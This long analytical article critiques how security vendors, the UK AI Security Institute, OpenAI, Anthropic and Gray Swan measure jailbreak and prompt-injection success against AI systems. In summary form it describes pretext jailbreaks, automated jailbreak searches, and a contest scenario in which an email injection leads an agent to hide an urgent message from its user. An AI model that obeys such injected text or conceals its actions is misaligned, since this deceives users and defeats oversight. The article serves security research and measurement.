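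False alarms are the opposite problem, and they matter more when attacks are rare. In a hypothetical example, an application receives a million messages, of which 1,000 are attacks. The detector catches 900 of the attacks and wrongly flags one in every 1,000 innocent messages, or 999 in total. More than half of the messages recorded as attacks would be false alarms. If the application answered these innocent messages normally, a careless judge could count the answers as successful jailbreaks.

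Even a careful person could struggle to tell some of these messages apart. *Understanding the Default Protection Layers of Generative AI Systems* (Karliner, 2024), a post on Pillar's blog, describes a "sophisticated attack" in which a user who claims to be developing a health app asks a medical chatbot how prescription drugs for chronic conditions affect the body. A real app developer could send the same message. The chatbot in the example refuses, so a count of attempts would include the message as a failed jailbreak.

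Many of the people whom the detector correctly flags may also mean no harm. Jackson lists four motives from the report, one of which is testing the system, either as an ethical hacker or out of curiosity. Security Boulevard quotes the report as saying that some attackers act from "curiosity or mischief". Students trying to get a tutoring program to misbehave would be an obvious source of such attacks in this sample. Neither Jackson nor Security Boulevard gives the share of attacks in each group, and any estimate would be partly guesswork, because logs record what people typed but not why.

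Some of the attacks in the data might also have come from Pillar's own product, which Sarig describes as continuously running automated stress tests on customers' applications. The company presents its data as real-world interactions, so it may well have excluded those tests, but it does not describe how in its public summaries.

Whether to count testers depends on how the figure is used. A success rate can reasonably include them, because a guardrail that fails against a student who is only testing it has still failed, but an estimate of how many criminals attack AI applications should leave them out.

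It is also unclear which protections failed in 20% of attempts. The announcement refers to the application's guardrails. Twelve days later, Karliner used the 20% as evidence that the protections that come with the model and its system prompt are weak, and argued that companies need a further layer of security, which Pillar sells. This reading is fair if Pillar's product was only observing. If the product was also blocking attacks, the 20% could include attacks that it then stopped, or it could count only attacks that got past it too, which would reflect much worse on Pillar.

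### Combining the percentages

Readers may want to combine the 20% with the five interactions. If each interaction is a separate attempt with a 20% chance of success, independent of the others, the formula for repeated attempts gives the chance of at least one success in five:

1 − 0.8^5 = 0.67

If an attempt is a single interaction, a 20% success rate means that about two thirds of attackers would succeed within five tries. But "attempt" could also mean a whole session of about five interactions. The 20% would then already include the repeated tries, and the chance per interaction would be 1 − 0.8^(1/5), or about 4%. Pillar's public summaries do not define an attempt, so the 20% figure does not show whether an attacker usually succeeds within five interactions. Both calculations also assume that interactions succeed or fail independently, which is unlikely within a single conversation.

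The two figures may be one finding stated in two ways. If one attempt in five succeeds, there are five attempts for every success. If Pillar counted each interaction as an attempt and divided all interactions by the number of successes, it would always get five. The match could also be a coincidence, and it is impossible to tell without knowing how Pillar calculated the figures.

The other tempting calculation multiplies the 20% by the 90%:

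0.20 × 0.90 = 0.18

Multiplying the 20% by the 90% appears to show that 18% of attempts leaked sensitive data. This is correct only if both percentages describe the same attacks, and the published wording suggests that they may not. The 20% refers to jailbreak attempts and the 90% to successful attacks, and SC Media says the report covers both jailbreaks and prompt injections. For example, 200 of 1,000 jailbreak attempts might succeed, with 100 of them leaking data, while another 800 prompt injections succeed and all leak data. Then 900 of the 1,000 successful attacks (90%) would leak data, but only 100 of the 1,000 jailbreak attempts (10%) would.

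Some readers have dropped the condition "successful". Williams (2024), in *Pillar Security reveals critical GenAI vulnerability risks*, refers to "a high 90% success rate in attacks resulting in sensitive data leaks". Even if both percentages describe the same attacks, anyone who reads this as 90% of all attempts would overstate the share of attempts that leak data fivefold.

### The value of live data, and the lack of a repeat

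Pillar's records come from applications in production, with their own instructions, filters and data, and most of the users presumably chose their own words and stopped when they wanted to. In laboratory tests, researchers choose the goals, write or generate the attacks, and often test a model outside any application. Such tests therefore can't replace records like Pillar's as evidence of which techniques people try on a real support chatbot, or how soon they give up.

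The data are good evidence that by 2024 people were attacking AI applications in production, often with simple techniques, and that some of them succeeded. If the longest attack lasted 14 minutes, a security team that reviews its logs the next morning will be too late to interrupt any of them, whether the times cover all attacks or only successful ones. But the 14-minute maximum may partly reflect how Pillar divided activity into attacks. If someone gave up and returned the next day, Pillar may have counted two short attacks instead of one long one.

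Nobody appears to have repeated the measurement. Pillar Security's list of posts, as of October 2026, includes no second edition, and the company's later study of live attack traffic used decoy servers instead of customers' applications. An outsider would need Pillar's logs and definitions to check the original. Another security company could publish figures for its own customers, but any difference from Pillar's figures might come from its detector or its customers. The most direct way to find out whether success rates have risen since 2024 would be for Pillar to repeat the measurement with the same definitions and applications.

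## Zscaler's 16 minutes: a figure from a vendor's own tests

Pillar Security recorded attacks that other people made on its customers' applications. Zscaler, a cloud security company based in San Jose, did the attacking itself, so it knew which systems it had tested and how many attacks it had sent. The results fill a four-page case study in Zscaler's *ThreatLabz 2026 AI Security Report* (2026), which came out in January:

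- Zscaler tested AI systems in "25+" enterprise environments.
- It launched more than 222,000 attacks, of which about 199,000 ran without error.
- The median time to the first critical failure was 16 minutes.
- 90% of systems failed within 1 hour 27 minutes.
- The fastest failure took one second.
- Every system had at least one critical vulnerability.

"Ran without error" means that the test worked, not that the attack succeeded. Zscaler does not explain what happened to the other 23,000 or so tests, about one in ten. If they were ordinary time-outs, leaving them out barely distorts the results. But if a system's defences cut the connection and the testing software recorded an error, leaving out those tests makes the system look weaker than it was.

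Zscaler's 16-minute median avoids one weakness of Pillar's 42 seconds. Every system eventually failed, so the median covers the whole sample without dropping unfinished cases. It is much less clear what counted as a critical failure and what the 16 minutes measured.

### What counted as a failure

Zscaler ranks the ten categories of test that systems failed most often:

| Test category | Failure rate |
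|---|---|
| Bias | 49% |
| Off-topic answers | 47% |
| Manipulation | 45% |
| Competitor check | 45% |
| Intentional misuse | 44% |
| Q&A | 44% |
| URL check | 43% |
| URL check, one shot | 36% |
| Privacy violation | 33% |
| Phishing | 30% |

The case study describes these categories only briefly. A bank's chatbot would presumably fail an off-topic test if a customer got it to write a poem, and a competitor check if it recommended a rival bank's mortgage. The bank wouldn't like either result, but neither involves theft. The Q&A tests check whether answers are stable and reliable, and a chatbot can fail them without being attacked. Privacy and phishing tests are closer to what most people would call a security attack, and they have the lowest failure rates in the table.

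Zscaler never defines "critical" in the report or identifies which categories could produce a critical failure. A leak of customer records would qualify under almost any definition. A biased answer could also qualify if the system screens job applicants, but a remark about a competitor seems unlikely to.

Zscaler may have applied a strict standard. The case study mentions "high-severity" issues, which suggests that the company ranked failures by seriousness. But Zscaler also writes that every system failed at least once and, in the next sentence, that every system had a critical vulnerability, as if these were the same finding. Zscaler's *AI Security 2026* (2026), an edition for Australia and New Zealand, gives 16 minutes as the time to the "first critical vulnerability" on one page and to the "first failure" on another. Desai, Bates and Shanker (2026), in the company blog post *AI is Now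 Default Enterprise Accelerator*, claim only that every system "failed at least once".

Many of the vulnerabilities Zscaler found seem to have had little to do with security. Zscaler sorts them into five areas and counts them in "pairs": 64 pairs (67.4%) for security, 61 (64.2%) for safety, 57 (60%) for business alignment, 40 (42.1%) for hallucination and trustworthiness, and 18 (18.9%) for custom tests. Dividing each count by its percentage gives a total of 95 pairs.

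Zscaler does not explain what a "pair" is. If it means an organisation and one of its AI systems, the testers examined 95 systems, nearly four per organisation, and 31 of them had no security vulnerability. The critical flaw that Zscaler reports in each of those 31 would then have to be of another kind, such as an unsafe answer or an invented fact.

Zscaler probably used an automated testing platform that it acquired when it bought the platform's maker, SPLX, a purchase recorded in CybersecTools' *Zscaler SPLX AI Model Security*. Zscaler does not name the tool in the case study, but it uses the platform's vocabulary of probes, strategies and variations. A probe is a set of attacks aimed at one kind of weakness. According to an older SplxAI manual for the platform, each probe has a risk priority. The default depends on the type of application, and the customer can change it. If "critical"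 came from these settings, the same off-topic answer could be rated critical for one organisation and minor for another.

### Why every system failed

With 199,000 completed attacks and 25 environments, each environment faced about 8,000 attacks. Suppose that each attack has only a 0.1% chance of success, independently of the others. By the formula for repeated attempts, the chance of at least one success is:

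1 − 0.999^8,000 = 0.9997

An environment that resists 999 out of 1,000 attacks would therefore almost certainly count as vulnerable. The chance that each of the 25 environments would have at least one successful attack is about 99%, so a test of this size could easily produce a "100% vulnerable" result for well-defended systems.

If the testers examined 95 systems, each would have faced about 2,100 attacks. With a 0.1% chance of success per attack, the chance of at least one success would fall to about 88%, so around 12 of the 95 systems should have withstood every attack. But a success chance of 0.5% per attack would again be enough to make nearly every system fail.

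Assuming the attacks were independent is generous, because many were altered copies of others, such as translations. The judge's false alarms have the opposite effect, because they also add up over thousands of tries. Zscaler publishes no error rate for its judge.

The failure rates in the table are far above 0.1%. At 30%, ten independent attacks would produce at least one success 97% of the time. So if any failure counts as critical, Zscaler could have reached 100% with far fewer than 8,000 attacks. But if critical failures were much rarer than the failures in the table, the result depends heavily on the number of attacks. The 100% figure doesn't show which is true, because it counts a system that fails one test in three the same as one that fails one in 1,000.

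The tests are still good evidence that AI systems companies build or use have flaws, and that these flaws are common in the systems sampled. When about a third of privacy tests expose a problem, the owners have reason to fix it, whatever "critical" means. Rare failures can matter too, because an attacker can automate thousands of tries if the application allows them. Zscaler's advice to keep testing doesn't depend on the exact percentage.

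Zscaler goes further when it calls critical failures "universal traits of enterprise AI systems today". Even if 25 randomly chosen environments had all failed, up to about 11% of all environments could still be free of such flaws, at the usual 95% confidence level. Zscaler also does not say how the organisations came to be tested, so they may not be a random sample.

### What the clock measured

An outside attacker has to find an application and get access to it before attacking it. If Zscaler used the platform described above, the application's owner had already taken care of both steps. In the current manual, Zscaler asks customers to supply connection details such as keys and addresses, and to let the platform through their network defences if necessary. Customers also describe the application's purpose and can upload documents that it uses. This is a sensible way to test, because testers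 can spend their time on the application itself. But the 16 minutes would then exclude the work of finding the application and getting access, which could be most of an attacker's work when the target is an internal company assistant.

The platform can also test a language model without the application around it, and customers can register systems that are still in development. Zscaler does not say how many of the systems in the case study were in live use.

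The time to the first failure also depends on the order of the probes, because the platform runs the probes in a test one after another, according to the manual. In a hypothetical scan of ten probes with 240 attacks each, against an application that accepts 60 requests per minute, each probe takes four minutes. If the application has only one serious weakness, the scan may find it within seconds when the first probe looks for it. Finding the same weakness would take at least 16 minutes if the fifth probe looks for it, and at least 36 minutes if the tenth does.

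Speed settings matter just as much. Customers set the maximum number of requests per minute and choose whether the platform sends them in parallel or one at a time. If the application in the example accepted 240 requests per minute instead of 60, the time would fall from 16 minutes to four. A slow application would look more robust than a fast one with the same flaws. The number of attacks before the first critical failure would have been a better measure, but Zscaler does not report it.

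If a scan sends one attack per second, it sends 960 in 16 minutes. If all systems were equally vulnerable, a median of 960 attacks would mean each attack had roughly a 0.07% chance of success. But with failure rates of 30% to 49%, the first failure should come within a few attacks. Either critical failures were much rarer than failures in general, which would support the idea of a strict standard, or the scans were slow, or they began with tests that systems usually passed.

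Some systems also probably resisted attack better than others, unless their scans ran more slowly. If every system had the same constant chance of failing in each minute, a median of 16 minutes would mean that 90% had failed by minute 53, but the reported figure is 87 minutes. The one-second record is weak evidence about the other systems because it is the most extreme result in the sample. One second is about long enough for a single prompt and a short reply.

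### Figures that are hard to reconcile

Zscaler reports that in 72% of enterprises "the very first test executed" found a critical vulnerability, and concludes that most organisations "fail immediately". If a test is a single prompt, it normally takes seconds. But if 72% of systems had failed within seconds, the median time to failure could not be 16 minutes.

The word "test" may refer to a whole series of probes, which the manual calls a test run. The two figures would then be compatible, because a test run can easily last longer than 16 minutes. But the enterprises would not have failed immediately, and 28% of them would have completed an entire run without a critical failure.

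The two figures may also count different things. The 72% refers to enterprises and the 16 minutes to systems, so an organisation's first system could fail on the first prompt while its others take much longer to fail. Nor does the percentage show how many enterprises were tested, since 72% could be 18 of 25 or, rounded, 21 of 29.

A chart of eight attack strategies has the same sample size, n = 135,443, next to every bar. This is probably the total for the whole chart, because eight samples of that size would add up to 1,083,544 attacks, nearly five times as many as Zscaler launched. Zscaler also says in the accompanying text that attacks with a single prompt had "the largest sample size", which cannot be true if all eight samples were equal. Readers therefore can't tell how many attacks each bar represents.

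This chart does not show that simple attacks work better, although Zscaler uses it to argue that "simplicity wins". Single-prompt attacks had the highest success rate, at 60%, but one of the strategies with a lower rate is "One-Shot With Retry", which, judging by its name, is a single prompt with further tries if it fails. An attacker who can try again should reach at least as many goals as one who can't. The rate with retries can be lower if Zscaler used the two strategies on different goals or systems, or if it counted every retry as a separate attempt.

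A chart of the ways testers altered their attacks has smaller problems. The labels "Default language" and "Multilanguage" each appear four times, with no explanation of how the rows differ. Zscaler included every type of alteration with at least 50 attempts. A failure rate of 50% from 50 attempts has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, so the order of the rows may be partly due to chance.

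These look like editing mistakes and don't show that the underlying data are wrong. But Zscaler has not published the data, so outsiders cannot correct the charts.

### From failed tests to breached companies

In the case study, Zscaler mostly writes that systems "failed", but in the key findings at the front of the same report it writes that most enterprise AI systems "can be breached in just 16 minutes". To most readers, a breach means that an intruder got in or that data got out. A chatbot that gives a biased answer has failed a test without being breached. "Most" is also slightly too strong, because 16 minutes is the median, the time by which half of the systems had failed.

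In its press release, Zscaler (2026) describes the tests first as "real adversarial conditions" and then, in the next sentence, as "controlled scans". The second description is more accurate, because the owners had authorised the tests and no real adversary took part. Zscaler also changes the verb in the press release, writing that systems "could be compromised" in 16 minutes.

News sites worded the claim differently. TechNewsWorld repeated that most systems could be compromised in 16 minutes, while DQ Channels changed "real" adversarial conditions to "simulated" ones. CIO Dive was the most careful. It reported that in tests at 25 companies, the median time to an AI system's first major failure was 16 minutes, and that the failures included biased and off-topic responses.

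The size of the sample in the rest of the report adds to the confusion. Zscaler analysed 989.3 billion AI transactions from about 9,000 organisations, but these record how employees use tools such as Grammarly and ChatGPT, not how quickly a system fails a test. The report's methodology page covers only the transactions, not the tests. In February 2026 Zscaler corrected its figure for the growth in transactions from 91% to 83%, which did not affect the test results.

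Some coverage combines the two samples. Kiteworks' *Enterprises Are Flying Blind Into the AI Security Crisis*, a post by another security vendor, introduces the test results by citing the trillion transactions and the 9,000 organisations. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Threats Loom as Enterprise Usage Jumps 91%* says that 100% of the AI systems "observed" had critical vulnerabilities, straight after ranking AI vendors by the usage data. A reader could easily conclude that Zscaler had found flaws in all 3,400-plus applications in its traffic data.

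Zscaler's edition for Australia and New Zealand presents the test results alongside the number of AI transactions in the two countries, although the tests were not specific to either. It also warns of critical vulnerabilities being found "in as little as 16 minutes". This wording presents the median as the minimum, which the same document gives as one second.

The largest change came later in 2026, with Zscaler's second report, the *Frontier AI Readiness Report* (2026). It covers how well whole company networks would withstand an attacker who uses the most capable AI models. Zscaler describes a seven-step attack in which the attacker breaks in through an exposed remote-access device, steals a password, moves through the company's applications, queries an unprotected AI system and sends data out of the network. Under the heading "Total time from initial scan to exfiltration", Zscaler then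 states that enterprise AI systems had a median time to first critical failure of 16 minutes.

The number and phrase match those from January, which were used for how long AI systems lasted in a scan. Zscaler gives no measured time for the seven steps together. It says it observed each component of the attack in the organisations it assessed, but this does not establish how long an attacker would need to complete them all.

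Underhill (2026) applied the figures to entire companies in *Zscaler Finds Critical AI Security Gaps Across Enterprises*, an article for the technology site eSecurity Planet. According to Underhill, Zscaler spent 90 days using AI models from Anthropic and OpenAI to assess dozens of real enterprise environments, and 90% of them "were compromised in under 90 minutes". In January, the 90% figure had referred to AI systems.

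Zscaler's own publicity invites this reading. Its announcement for an online seminar, *90 Days With Frontier AI*, promises lessons from assessments at dozens of enterprises in which the company's team operated "the same way an adversary would". But in the readiness report, Zscaler says that it did not apply the frontier models to other organisations' environments, and that it first tested them on its own infrastructure. Witts (2026) also reports, in *Frontier AI Models Are Collapsing The Exploit Window, Zscaler Warns*, that the 90 days of testing were against Zscaler's own environment. For its customers, the company assessed which systems were exposed to the internet and how their security controls were configured, which can reveal weaknesses but does not measure how long an attack takes.

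## The UK AI Security Institute's expert hours: how long a universal jailbreak takes to find

Zscaler's 16 minutes was the time a scan needed to find a first serious failure in a company's AI system. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body founded in 2023, measures how long an expert needs to find a universal jailbreak for one of the most advanced models. Its best-known result comes from its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report*. A universal jailbreak took 10 minutes to find for one model and more than seven hours for another released about six months later.

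The seven hours went into finding the jailbreak. Once an expert has found one, anyone can paste it into a chatbot in seconds, so the institute's result doesn't contradict Pillar Security's figure of 42 seconds.

### What the institute times

The institute's testers pose as attackers and try to extract answers that violate the developer's policies. They count a universal jailbreak only if the answers it elicits are nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about his team's work at the institute, Davies (2025) distinguished this from getting a model to say "something toxic" once. The standard is much stricter than Zscaler's.

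For the comparison between 10 minutes and seven hours, however, the AI Security Institute describes success as a high rate of compliance with harmful requests. The institute warns that compliance may not indicate risk, because it doesn't show whether the model's answers are accurate or usable by a novice.

The institute doesn't explain when it starts counting the time. It writes of "expert effort", which suggests hours of work rather than calendar time, but it doesn't say whether those hours include time when only a computer is working. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article, describes four of the institute's experts using a custom algorithm to send a chatbot thousands of automated prompts until it complied. If such a program ran overnight, an expert might do only one hour of work during a twelve-hour attack.

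The institute also doesn't say how much of the safeguards its testers could see in these two tests. It withholds the details of its high-risk test tasks to prevent misuse, and according to The Star it shares much of its research only with certain government agencies and companies. Publishing a working jailbreak would help attackers, but the secrecy prevents outsiders from repeating the measurement.

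### Ten minutes against seven hours

The AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks in every system whose safeguards it tested, so only the time needed to find one can distinguish a strong safeguard from a weak one. That time rose from 10 minutes to seven hours, which the institute reports as a roughly 40-fold increase in effort. The ratio is sensitive to rounding, since it would be about 53 if the 10 minutes were really 8, and 30 if they were 14.

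The institute compares two models, which it doesn't name, and gives one time for each. The chart's caption refers to "an expert red-teamer", so each figure may come from a single person. The institute gives no range, and another expert, or the same expert on another attempt, might have needed three hours or fifteen.

The two times also cover different kinds of work. The tester broke the earlier model by finding and applying an already public vulnerability, whereas the later model required a new jailbreak. The 10 minutes therefore exclude the time someone else spent discovering that vulnerability. If the discovery had taken six hours, the total for the earlier model would be 6 hours 10 minutes, and the 40-fold increase would almost disappear.

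The later model was still an improvement. An attacker who can only copy published methods could break the earlier model but apparently not the later one, so most people probably couldn't break the later one. But the 40-fold increase doesn't measure how much the model improved, because a developer could produce much of that increase by fixing one well-known flaw.

Progress can also look rapid or very muted depending on which systems and kinds of misuse are compared, as the institute acknowledges. It had evaluated more than 30 advanced systems by then, though not necessarily their safeguards. Davies said that some of the latest models took about 30 minutes to break and others about five hours. Comparing the institute's 10-minute model with a newer one that took 30 minutes would have shown a threefold increase.

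The AI Security Institute's website summary, *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, refers to two models and adds that the progress "is not universal". The UK government's press release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, is less careful and says the time rose "between model generations". Computer Weekly then wrote that it rose "across multiple model generations". The two models are unnamed and may come from different companies, so they may not be successive generations of the same model.

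The institute sells no security products, so it lacks Zscaler's commercial reason to make attacks look quick. But it has no regulatory power over the developers it tests, so it relies on their cooperation, and the UK government wants the work to look useful. The government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) describes the testing as "visible proof of the UK's commitment to responsible AI development". Both the government and the developers benefit from a large increase in the time it takes to find a jailbreak.

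### Why one model can take five hours or ten minutes

The time depends heavily on what the attacker wants. Davies cited a model that took about five hours to break for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other harmful content. This 30-fold difference within one model is nearly as large as the headline difference between two models.

Developers cause much of this difference by concentrating their defences on certain kinds of misuse. They may add a monitoring model that looks only for help with biological weapons, which leaves only the main model's training to stop other forbidden requests. The AI Security Institute suggests that some subjects are also easier to defend because they have few harmless uses, so a strict filter blocks fewer legitimate users. The testers found that even within one kind of misuse, some models answered certain malicious requests without any jailbreak.

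This helps to explain why public claims about the same model conflict. A developer can truthfully report that experts needed hours to get help with a biological weapon, even if a user posts an offensive reply from the model the same afternoon, because neither result is much evidence about the other.

Models with open weights, which anyone can download and modify, are even harder to protect. Users can cheaply train away the model's refusals or switch off the monitoring, and the developer can't fix copies people have already downloaded. The institute reports very short attack times for these models, similar to those for closed models with weak defences.

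A more capable model isn't necessarily much harder to break. The institute compared models' scores on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, with how well they resisted attacks, and found that differences in capability accounted for less than 10% of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). That corresponds to a correlation of about 0.31, and Davies noted the weak tendency for more capable models to resist better. He attributes the large gains in resistance to developers' investment in defences.

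The institute calculated the R² from attack success rates in a public competition it ran with Gray Swan AI, not from the expert hours. GPQA is also an imperfect measure of capability, which could make a real relationship look weaker. The result is good evidence against assuming that greater capability alone will make models secure, but it can't show how many more hours a more capable model would take to break.

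### The times reported in 2026

As of October 2026, the AI Security Institute's list of posts, *Updates on AISI's work*, includes no second Trends Report. The newer results come mainly from OpenAI's system cards, which describe the safety tests of its new models.

| Model tested | Kind of misuse | Expert time | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier unnamed model | Biological | 10 minutes | Not reported |
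| Later unnamed model | Biological | Over 7 hours | Not reported |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | Cyber | 6 hours | OpenAI made changes, but the institute could not verify the final version |
| GPT-5.6, July 2026 | Cyber | Often "within hours" | OpenAI worked to block the reported jailbreaks, but the institute expected to find similar ones |

The institute's jailbreak of GPT-5.5 worked on every malicious request OpenAI supplied, including in long tasks where the model acted as an agent. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but the institute couldn't check the result because the version it received was misconfigured. OpenAI reports that its final version blocked every verified high-severity jailbreak from its other outside testers, but that does not show whether it blocked the institute's.

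The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* also reports six hours, and The Star reports the same figure for what it calls OpenAI's newest chatbot. The three accounts presumably describe the same test, so their agreement doesn't make the figure more certain.

The GPT-5.6 result is less precise but covers several rounds of testing. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the institute found universal jailbreaks in every round, and these seemed to leave the model's hacking ability intact. The testers could read the reasoning of the model that monitors conversations, knew the exact wording of OpenAI's policy, and saw immediately how the safeguards had classified each message. An ordinary attacker lacks these advantages and would probably have needed longer.

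OpenAI had also searched for universal jailbreaks automatically, using more than 700,000 GPU-hours. With the safeguards on and the best jailbreak from this search, the model completed 10% of a set of cybersecurity tasks, and after further fixes it completed none. Yet the institute's experts often succeeded within hours. So a long unsuccessful search by one method is weak evidence that a different method will also take long.

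The jailbreak-testing section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives no time-to-jailbreak figure from the institute. It reports that four private red-teaming organisations found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria, which required a jailbreak to get past the policies and preserve the model's ability. OpenAI's own searches found new jailbreaks that produced help with developing exploits, and OpenAI says it added protections against them. These results suggest stronger safeguards than before, but they can't extend the institute's series of times, because the testers were different and OpenAI doesn't report how many hours they spent.

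The six-hour result for GPT-5.5 is a reason not to treat the 40-fold increase as a trend. If the time had grown 40-fold again in the next six months, a universal jailbreak would have taken about 280 hours, or seven working weeks, and none of the published times is close to that. The result doesn't show that safeguards have weakened since the seven-hour test, because it concerns hacking and the earlier test concerned biology.

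### Anthropic's bounty and public demonstration

Anthropic has tested its safeguards with much larger groups of people. Its constitutional classifiers are separate models that screen the main model's inputs and outputs for forbidden material. *Constitutional Classifiers* describes the first test, in which Anthropic invited people to attack an early version for a bounty. In February 2025, Anthropic opened a revised version to the public for a week.

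| | Bounty programme | Public demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 183 | 339 |
| Estimated total time | Over 3,000 hours | About 3,700 hours |
| Task | Ten forbidden questions | Eight levels, each with a forbidden question |
| Result | No universal jailbreak | Four people passed all eight levels, one of them with a universal jailbreak |
| Who set the task and judged success | Anthropic | Anthropic |

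The early version also refused many harmless requests, which made it impractical for everyday use. Anthropic made the revised version less strict, so a reader might conclude that this is why someone finally broke it. The numbers are too small to show that. If each participant has a 1 in 339 chance of finding a universal jailbreak, independently of the others, the chance that all 183 bounty participants fail is:

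(1 − 1/339)^183 = 0.58

A bounty with no universal jailbreak and a demonstration with one are therefore quite compatible with equally strong safeguards.

The 3,700 hours and the institute's seven also measure different things, so they don't show that Anthropic's safeguard was 500 times stronger. The 3,700 hours, an average of about 11 per person, include the time of everyone who failed, many of whom may have had little experience, while the seven hours cover only the work of an expert who succeeded. The institute has also tested Anthropic's classifiers, and Davies said his team found several attacks and helped fix them. In its review of 2025, the institute reported that biosecurity testing with OpenAI and Anthropic had revealed dozens of vulnerabilities, including new universal jailbreak paths.

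The crowd's results are more useful for estimating how rare the necessary skill is. Among people interested enough to try, one in 339 found a universal jailbreak in a week. The true share could easily be several times higher or lower, and it depends on Anthropic's choice of questions and its standard for a complete answer.

Whether a jailbreak counts as successful can depend on who judges it, as a dispute in June 2026 showed. Anthropic had released Fable 5 with classifiers that, according to its system card, detect cyber requests and pass them to an older model, Opus 4.8. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026) reported that someone had got past the restriction on cyberattacks within days. Kovacs reports in SecurityWeek that Anthropic disagreed, concluding that Fable 5 had not produced some of the published outputs and that the rest contained only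 general information from public sources.

Some of the outputs may have come from the older model, which would be a failure of the whole application only if that model should also have refused. Anthropic was judging its own safeguard, and it addressed how much harm the outputs could do, while the critics were asking whether the restriction held. The rules for Fable 5 make such disagreements likely. Anthropic blocks many everyday security tasks, such as developing exploits for an authorised test, because it can't yet limit access to people with a legitimate purpose. A user can therefore break the rules without getting anything dangerous. "Within days" also refers to the time since the release, so it doesn't show how many hours anyone worked.

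### Does a longer search make a model safer?

A seven-hour search has to succeed only once, because the expert can share the jailbreak. If the expert shares it with 999 other people, the search time averages about 25 seconds per user (25,200 seconds divided by 1,000). The institute's own 10-minute test depended on this kind of sharing.

Developers can block a jailbreak once they learn of it, so the harm it does depends on how long it keeps working and how many people obtain it. The institute's hours don't measure either of these. A criminal who keeps a jailbreak secret may be able to use it for months. Sharing it widely lets more people use it but also makes the developer more likely to find out about it.

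Old jailbreaks seem to be losing their effect on some newer models. Hall (2026), in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*, reports that of the jailbreaks already known to 0DIN, a company that collects such flaws, 130 still worked on Anthropic's Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5. Hall calls the 11 a minimum because Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 before 0DIN had finished testing. 0DIN gains from showing that flaws remain, but its data show a large improvement. Because the data cover known attacks, they can't show that new ones have become equally rare.

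Testers also improve between models. OpenAI notes that its private red teams bring techniques and knowledge from earlier work to each launch. Davies said that whenever defenders made progress, his team developed more sophisticated attacks. If experts took six hours to break both last year's model and this year's, the newer safeguard could still be much stronger, since it withstood better attackers for the same time. Conversely, the first test of an unfamiliar defence may take long because the experts are learning how it works, and later tests may go faster.

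Automation could make expert hours a poor measure of how hard an attack is. In February 2026 the AI Security Institute announced a technique that automatically generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. An attacker with such a program may need little expert time but many queries. Developers could then do more to protect a model by detecting and closing suspicious accounts than by making each jailbreak harder to write. OpenAI already suspends or bans some accounts for suspected misuse, and the institute's times may not reflect that obstacle.

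Effort is still worth measuring. OpenAI argues that serious hacking with a model takes dozens to hundreds of steps. If an attacker needs a new jailbreak for each step, the work becomes slow and laborious, whereas one universal jailbreak can cover them all. The time needed to find a universal jailbreak is therefore a better indicator of the risk of serious misuse than the time needed to get a single bad answer. The AI Security Institute also expects novices to need far longer than its experts, so a safeguard that takes an expert seven hours to break may stop most people.

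The institute argues more broadly that strong safeguards on today's best models can delay widespread access to dangerous capabilities, giving governments and companies time to prepare. It calls this period an "adaptation buffer". It expects the delay to be temporary because these capabilities will become cheaper over time, and other developers will eventually build similar models, some with weak safeguards or none.

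Such a buffer depends on how few people can find a universal jailbreak, whether they share it and how quickly developers block it. Expert hours are at best an indirect measure of the first of these. Seven hours of expert work doesn't create a buffer by itself, because preparing for a new threat takes months or years. Davies called attack time "a pretty rough metric" and said his team was working on better ones.

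## Public competitions and repeated-attempt tests: low success per try, high success per target

The UK AI Security Institute's figures for expert hours are based on the work of a few specialists. In a public competition, hundreds or thousands of people attack the same prepared targets, and the organisers log both failures and successes. Typically only a few attempts in a hundred succeed, but someone breaks almost every target.

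### 1.8 million attempts against 22 models

In March and April 2025 the security firm Gray Swan ran what was then the largest public contest of this kind, sponsored by the UK institute, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. According to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), almost 2,000 people competed for $171,800 in prizes. They attacked agents built on 22 models in 44 invented scenarios. For example, an agent acting as a medical clerk was not allowed to reveal other patients' records, and a pharmaceutical sales agent was not allowed to charge more than the legal price for insulin. Participants could write to the agent directly or plant instructions in material it would read, and they didn't know which model they were attacking.

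Automated judges ruled first, and human experts from the government institutes could settle appeals. Appeals probably raise the count of successes slightly, because participants have a reason to contest wrongly rejected attacks but no reason to report wrongly accepted ones.

More than 62,000 of about 1.8 million attempts (3.4%) succeeded, yet participants repeatedly broke all 22 models in every scenario. The 22 models and 44 scenarios make 968 combinations, which received about 1,860 attempts each on average. Even if every attempt had only a 0.25% chance of success, the formula for repeated attempts gives a 99% chance that a given combination would fall at least once. Participants would therefore likely have broken every model even if the models had been much more robust.

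The success rate per attempt is better for ranking the models. Gray Swan reports that it ranged from 1.47% to 6.49% across models, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet among the most robust. The ranking isn't entirely fair, because OpenAI's o3 joined late, after participants had had weeks to practise on other models.

An average over all participants also doesn't show how much the best of them achieved. Gray Swan credits one person with 924 "unique breaks", which tied for first place. If a unique break is one model beaten in one scenario, this person alone succeeded in 95% of the 968 model-scenario combinations.

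The same paper also reports an overall success rate of 12.7%, nearly four times the 3.4% figure. It breaks the higher rate down into 5.7% for direct attacks and 27.1% for indirect prompt injection, but doesn't explain why the two overall rates differ. Gray Swan's next contest offers a possible explanation.

### Hijackings that the user doesn't notice

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a three-week contest with 464 participants, 13 models and $40,000 in prizes. The contest covered only indirect prompt injection. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took a harmful action and its final reply hid this from the user. In one scenario, text in a marketing email gets an assistant to mark an urgent message about a contract as read and leave it out of the summary. A program checked the action, and a language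 model scored the reply.

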